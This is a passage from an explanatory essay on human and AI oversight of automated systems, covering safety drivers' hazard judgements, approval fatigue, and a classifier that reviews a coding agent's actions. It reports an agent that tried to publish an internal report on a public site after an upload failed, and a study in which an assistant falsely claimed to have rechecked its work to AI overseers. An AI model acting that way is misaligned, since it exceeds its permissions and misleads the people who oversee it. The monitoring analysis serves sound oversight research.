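Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more observation can't resolve this in general. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any R whatever, some planner produces exactly the behaviour observed. The proof is short: take a planner that ignores R and always outputs that behaviour. Here are three accounts of the driver that predict the same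 braking:

- She wants to avoid crashes and falsely believes that one is coming.
- She wants to stop early at queues and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to crash and always chooses the action that serves her wishes worst.

The third account is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra lines of code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the second kind of account, in which a person wants precisely what she does, tends to be simpler than the reasonable one. A program that prefers simple explanations would therefore tend to favour the conclusion that cars should brake early.

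One proposed solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. For example, a system could assume that drivers don't want to crash. These assumptions aren't entirely arbitrary, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they already share many of them. The Lunar Lander study made the same type of assumption by using tasks with known goals, which explains why learning beliefs first worked so much better than learning everything at once. For safety drivers, engineers could stage drives on a test track with agreed penalties for a crash and a needless stop. Asking the driver why she braked also helps if the program can assume that she knows the reason and answers honestly.

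Lang and Forré's theorems are consistent with this result because they take the belief model as known. Building that model still requires assumptions.

### How accurate must the belief model be?

In the cyclist example, suppose that engineers model the overseer as having assigned a collision a probability of 0.3 when she really assigned it 0.6. To account for the extra −60 in her judgement, the program infers that a collision is worth −60 ÷ 0.3 = −200, when its true value is −100. The car will then value a close pass with a 1% risk of collision at −3 instead of −2. If waiting behind the cyclist is worth −2.5, the car will wait when it should pass.

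The error depends on the ratio of the overseer's actual belief to the belief the system attributes to her, so the system can infer her values less reliably when her belief is weak. If she thought a collision had a 2% chance and the system took her to believe 1%, it would infer that she considers a collision twice as bad as she does.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, small, adversarially designed biases in behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But Hong and Bhatia also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Under these assumptions, better models of people would reliably lead to better inferences. Their experiments with simulated and human data support this.

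Ignoring an overseer's false beliefs is also risky. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared programs given a correct model of a person's irrationality with programs that assumed the usual random errors. In a simulated driving task and others, wrongly assuming random errors did far more damage than the irrationality itself. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot with the wrong model of a person's options learns the opposite of what that person wants.

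The same paper found that some wrong assumptions do much less harm than others, so engineers may be able to err in the safer direction. In the cyclist example, attributing too little false belief to the overseer makes collisions look worse than they are. Attributing too much makes them look more acceptable, and a modelled belief of 0.9 would give a collision a value of only −67. Engineers who are unsure how mistaken an overseer was should therefore lean towards assuming less false belief.

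### Explaining away a correct warning

Suppose the car does brush against the cyclist. The overseer sees the contact and scores the pass at −101, but the car's sensors miss it, so its record shows a close pass and no collision. A program with a belief model can explain her judgement by inferring that she wrongly believed there was a collision. Although it has learned her values perfectly, it will still score the pass at −1 and train the car to repeat it, whereas a naive learner would at least have learned to stay away from cyclists.

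The program could explain away any judgement from −1 to −101 by attributing to the overseer whatever degree of belief in a collision fits. If it may choose that degree after receiving the judgement, no warning in that range can count against its own account of events. The car whose model left out horses made the same mistake about the order to slow down.

Lang and Forré assume a system capable enough to recognise the true features. They leave for future work the case in which an evaluator has information that the system lacks. This case is ordinary for safety drivers, since one of the main reasons for having a driver is to notice what the sensors miss.

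One remedy is to set the belief model in advance, using what the overseer could see and experiments on how people perceive such scenes. If the model predicts a belief of 0.6 and a judgement of −61, but the overseer's judgement is −101, engineers can treat the extra −40 as a sign that she saw something. They can also refuse to reclassify a warning until a source other than the car's own recordings, such as another vehicle's camera, confirms that there was no hazard. Finally, they can restrict belief models to training, so that the car still stops when the driver brakes, whatever it infers about her reasons.

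The overseer of 10,000 situations produced 199 false alarms and 45 needed interventions. A belief model that removes 90% of the false alarms from the training data would remove about 179. If each false alarm left in the data causes the car to make one needless stop, each correct warning discarded causes it to miss one hazard, and a miss is 55 times as bad as a needless stop, then the model does more harm than good once it discards more than about 7% of the correct warnings, or roughly three of the 45.

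Engineers can't measure that percentage from the car's logs, because the software is most likely to discard a correct warning when the logs show no hazard. They could measure it on a test track by hiding from the software an obstacle that the driver can plainly see, then checking whether the software attributes her braking to a false belief.

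## What makes hazard judgements more reliable?

A belief model can keep a needless stop out of the training data, but it can't prevent that stop from forcing the car behind to brake. Engineers and employers can also try to improve the overseeing driver's judgement. A display that shows what the car is about to do can raise her sensitivity (d′), her ability to tell danger from safety. Incentives, alerts and workload mainly change her criterion (c), the amount of evidence she wants before acting. If her judgement stays poor, engineers can still make her mistakes less harmful.

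If a training course halves needless stops only by making drivers less willing to stop, they will also miss more hazards. An employer who mistakes this change in criterion for a gain in sensitivity can make things worse.

### Showing what the system is about to do

For the first 0.9 seconds of the approach to the queue, a working car and a failed one look the same, so the driver's d′ is zero. Suppose engineers project a marker onto the windscreen over any obstacle the car plans to stop for. The marker appears on 99% of approaches where the car will stop and on 1% of those where it won't, perhaps because the car plans to stop but its brakes are faulty. A driver who brakes whenever the marker is missing will catch 99% of the failures and needlessly stop 1% of the working cars, which is a d′ of about 4.7.

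If the car fails on one approach in a thousand, the chance of failure is 9% when the marker is missing and about 1 in 99,000 when it is visible. When a miss is 55 times as bad as a needless stop, braking is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 1 in 56, so she should brake when the marker is missing and not when it is visible. But on the earlier figures she has only 0.34 seconds to decide, which leaves little time to read a display. And if the marker appears and the car then fails to stop, she is less likely to step in than she would have been with no marker display.

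Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025), in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, compared three ways of showing drivers this information on a head-up display in a simulator. They tracked drivers' eyes, tested their knowledge of the situation, and measured how well they took over in simple and complex traffic. Young drivers performed better with an augmented-reality display. This gives some support for showing drivers more information, but skilful takeovers don't show that drivers correctly judged whether they needed to take over.

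A system can also show how sure it is, which helps if its confidence drops when it is wrong. *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity, and derives conditions under which people do better with a less accurate system that has more of it. For example, suppose that a person who is right 80% of the time can get advice from one of two systems:

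- The first is right 90% of the time and always equally confident. She does best to follow it, and is right 90% of the time.
- The second is right only 86% of the time. It is confident in three quarters of cases, where it is right 98% of the time, and unsure in the rest, where it does no better than a coin. If she follows it when it is confident and otherwise decides for herself, she is right 93.5% of the time (provided that the cases it finds hard are no harder than usual for her).

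In the accompanying experiment, people made perceptual judgements using AI advice that varied in accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity. The results agreed with the theory, and in some conditions the less accurate advice was more useful. However, Sterz and colleagues, citing work by Green, note that confidence scores and training seem to have inconsistent benefits.

They also describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with some guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Limiting the person to this set made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. But like the agent in the oversight game, a car that worked this way wouldn't defer to a person about a danger it hadn't detected.

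Whether a display shows evidence or a verdict may affect how reliably people judge hazards. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an analyst whose AI system suggests a match, highlights evidence for it and gives a high confidence score. It argues that the suggestion can change how much evidence she considers enough, and therefore which errors she makes. A message like "safe to continue" could affect a driver in the same way, and a test that counted only correct answers might not detect the change.

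For remote staff, the most relevant experiment so far is the one with the driving game. Players stayed on the road better when a program replaced frozen images with predicted ones. Wider views, engine sound and a fixed picture size should help too, given the errors people make when they judge approaching cars on a monitor, but the evidence for this comes from laboratory tasks. In Austin, a few seconds of video of the school bus's lights might have prevented the false "No", although every extra view gives staff more to watch.

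### Practice on cases with known outcomes

Drivers seldom find out whether a stop was necessary. An employer could show them replays of past events, ask when they would stop the car, and then reveal what the car would have done otherwise.

In the closest experiment, the virtual-reality study of approaching cars, feedback after each trial mainly shifted people's criterion and did little to improve their sensitivity. Replays might improve sensitivity more if they show a cue that people can learn, such as the way a particular car eases off before it brakes. Practice would not help with the first 0.9 seconds at the queue, when there is no cue to learn.

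The share of replays that show real hazards also matters. A trainer will be tempted to make it half, because uneventful driving is dull. Suppose the overseer with a d′ of 3.3 adapts perfectly to this mix and considers a miss 55 times as bad as a needless stop. Her best threshold in training is a likelihood ratio of 1/55. On the road, where only 0.5% of situations are hazardous, it should be 3.6. If she keeps her training threshold there, then in 10,000 situations she will catch practically all of the 50 hazards but stop needlessly about 3,200 times instead of 199.

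Experience with a system seems to make people more patient. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising an exploring robot relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping, whereas experts gave it more time and stepped in when it was inefficient or failing. Some novices moved towards the experts' approach over time. Experts may recognise trouble better, or they may merely wait longer. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the robot would have freed itself.

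### Incentives and alerts

A company that disciplines drivers for accidents but ignores needless stops encourages them to stop too often. It could instead deduct M points from a driver's bonus for each miss and k points for each intervention, whether or not the intervention was needed. The driver then does best to intervene when the chance of a hazard exceeds k/M. Setting k to M/56 gives the threshold of 1 in 56.

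This scheme is appealing because nobody has to establish which interventions were needed. But the company has to find out about the misses, and a driver who loses points for saving a life will resent it. The scheme is also based on the decision rule rather than on any experiment, and Lynn and colleagues report that people adapt poorly to payoffs in detection tasks, which counts against it.

The evidence for alerts is better. In the track experiment with distracted drivers, a collision warning roughly halved how often the test driver had to step in. But an alert is also a detector with a criterion, and its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the person. Suppose an alert sounds in 98% of hazards and 5% of safe situations, and the overseer of the 10,000 situations considers intervening only when it sounds.

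| | Hazards caught (of 50) | False alarms | Total cost, counting a miss as 55 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 45 | 199 | 474 |
| Alert whose errors are unrelated to hers | 44 | 10 | 340 |
| Alert that also sounds at the same 199 queues | 44 | 199 | 529 |

In the last row, she would be better off without the alert. An alert based on distance and closing speed will probably sound at queues, because those quantities mislead her too.

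In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor course. After each alert, they decided whether the robot needed help and, if so, placed waypoints for it to follow. Meanwhile, they had to check the objects the robot had identified. Before the study, the researchers let the robot explore without human intervention to find out where it got into difficulty. This is an easy way to get some ground truth when the worst outcome is a stuck robot, but people testing cars among pedestrians can't use it.

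### When people approve almost everything

An overseer who faces too many decisions may stop judging each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as "approval fatigue" in users of Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asked for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

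Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It may be right, but the rate alone can't show this. If 50 in 10,000 requests were dangerous, a careful user who rejected only those would approve 99.5%.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected (of 50) | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Overcautious | 50 | 250 | 97% |
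| Careless | 7 | 293 | 97% |

The perfect reviewer has the highest approval rate of the three. The other two have equal rates, although one of them lets 43 dangerous commands through. The comparison with plans isn't decisive either, because a user can reject a safe plan when she wants something else.

A planted hazard is much more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

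This decline looks like fatigue, but as with vigilance tasks, we would need to know how often the testers rejected *safe* commands to tell whether they had become less discerning or just readier to approve. If they rejected safe commands 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which would mean they were poor at recognising danger and strongly inclined to approve. This estimate is very rough because it combines data from two groups of people. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, and people may be more careful with their own projects.

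Asking too often can also lead users to bypass permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that does this, so their users give up the chance to judge individual commands.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Some interventions do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. If engineers make a needless intervention ten times less harmful, the overseer's optimal threshold falls tenfold, from 3.6 to 0.36. She then catches about 49 of the 50 hazards and raises about 860 false alarms instead of 199. Total harm still falls by about two thirds. A good remedy can therefore produce many more false alarms, and a company that judged it by counting interventions would think it had failed.

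Slowing down gently is one such intervention. Suppose that in the 45 m example the car immediately begins to slow at 2 m/s² and does nothing more. The driver then has 1.9 seconds, instead of 0.34, to decide on an emergency stop and still avoid the obstacle. If the alarm is false and the car returns to its original speed after a second of slowing, it arrives about 0.13 seconds late, and the driver behind hardly notices. However, a car that has failed to detect the obstacle won't start to slow, so something independent of the failed part has to trigger the slowing, such as a second sensor or a rule about speed near junctions.

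In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026), users who saw a service robot going wrong could press a single button to make it plan again. They interacted with the robot more often but were less anxious, and the button was effective for failures that the robot couldn't detect. However, the button doesn't prevent missed failures. Some users tended not to press it even when the robot was failing, although they were at an event where they were watching it closely.

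A safe stop can also replace a rushed handover. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* gave its driver 30 seconds to take over, with a warning tone every five seconds, and stopped when the time was up. The study looked at people who had just been asleep and did not compare this arrangement with an immediate handover. Thirty seconds is far longer than the queue allows, and a stationary car can be a hazard on a motorway.

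Gentle slowing and safe stops mainly reduce the harm from false alarms. To reduce the harm from misses, engineers can make the system's actions reversible. If an agent works on a copy of a database, an engineer who wrongly approves a deletion can restore the original. Sandboxing also limits the harm from misses, by isolating an agent's tools so that a bad command can't do damage outside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because engineers have to configure it for each new capability. Some actions can't be undone. When one of Anthropic's agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site. Deleting a report from such a site doesn't help if somebody has already copied it.

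The case for reversibility is based on the harm that errors cause, not on experiments with overseers. Such experiments should test whether people look less carefully at actions they believe they can undo.

### Letting an AI system do the reviewing

Since August 2026, a classifier, rather than the user, has reviewed Claude Code's actions by default on most individual and team plans. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

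The classifier in Anthropic's study blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected only six that it had let through. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, so adding the testers would have raised the rate by just over half a percentage point. Testers rejected only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so both apparently found some of the same commands hard to judge.

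But a classifier that blocked 89% of all commands would get the same score, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its classifier blocks safe ones. The closest figure comes from Gusto, a customer, where about 10% of sessions contain a block. That rules out such indiscriminate blocking, but it isn't a false-alarm rate. Anthropic also sells the product and had just decided to change the default. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

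False alarms were the problem in the study by Chen and colleagues, in which five AI overseers made 4,551 usable judgements on 19 restaurant requests. The researchers tested four versions of the account of the assistant's checking, ranging from no account to a claim that the assistant had rechecked the requirement that a faulty recommendation broke. That false claim didn't fool the overseers, who caught at least 99% of the planted errors with every version and named the right fault in 98% of these cases.

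Correct recommendations fared worse. Here is how often the three most susceptible models wrongly rejected them, first with no account and then with the most elaborate account.

| Model | Reviews without restaurant names | Reviews with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

Two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed little when the names were removed, but they still rejected at least a fifth of the correct recommendations. One rejected 22% with the names and 30% without them, and the other rejected 26% and 37%, differences that could be due to chance. Because both models come from one company, the study can't show what made them steadier.

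Without restaurant names, the models' stated reason for about 60% of their wrong rejections was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this reason. About half of the remaining wrong rejections came from treating a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. Chen and colleagues recommend labelling evidence with its subject, and removing or shortening the assistant's account before a susceptible overseer sees it. A dashboard warning that doesn't identify the object it refers to may have the same fault as an unlabelled review.

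A person could not always have caught these errors by checking the cases where the AI overseer was unsure, either. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was a more useful signal, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances.

AI overseers caught 99% of errors when the task was to compare restaurants with a list of requirements and the review that exposed each error was always in view. They should not be expected to catch physical hazards at that rate. At the queue, the correct judgement depends on what the car will do next. An AI overseer that saw only the road would find the first 0.9 seconds as ambiguous as the driver does, and one with access to the car's plan could share the car's mistakes.

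### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance much more directly than needless intervention. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
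- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The article does not expressly mention needless intervention or a tendency to trust a system too little. An operator who stops a machine at every doubt is using a power that the article requires her to have. The duties to help her understand the system and interpret its output should reduce her false alarms, and the safe-state requirement should limit the harm they do. An accident caused by a needless stop is also arguably among the risks that oversight must minimise, since the article covers risks that arise when people use the system as intended. But a provider could train overseers thoroughly about automation bias without mentioning false alarms and still appear to comply.

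These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. In general, the rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date.

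The amendment also changed how the requirements apply to machinery, which affects the operator beside a factory robot. The Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has not yet written them, so it is not yet clear how they will treat a robot that drops its load when somebody stops it.

### What an organisation can measure

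Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means recognising when the system behaves badly and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means intervening when the system is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right, ideally so that the person and system together outperform either alone. Their description of synergy is the only one that explicitly includes the risks that human intervention introduces.

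An organisation could test each of these differently.

| Aim | What to measure | Where the ground truth comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Time until the person has stable control | Planned failures in a simulator |
| Error detection | Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Planted hazards and situations known to be safe |
| Synergy | Harm with oversight, compared with the system alone and the person alone | Controlled trials, or replays where a trial would be too dangerous |

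Gaube and colleagues also distinguish overseers who act in real time from those who review data from many cases and redesign the system or the job. The second group can see things that a driver can't. For example, if one driver stops the same car four times as often as her colleagues on the same route, she probably uses different criteria from theirs, and the company can find out whose are closer to what it wants.

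The tests needn't be very large. With 100 planted hazards, an organisation can estimate a hit rate of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, and with 1,000 safe situations it can estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within about 1 point. But planting hazards makes overseers expect them more often. If the organisation adds 100 planted hazards to 10,000 situations that contain 50 real ones, hazards become three times as common. An overseer who adapts will lower her threshold to about a third of its proper value, and she may keep it there after the tests end.
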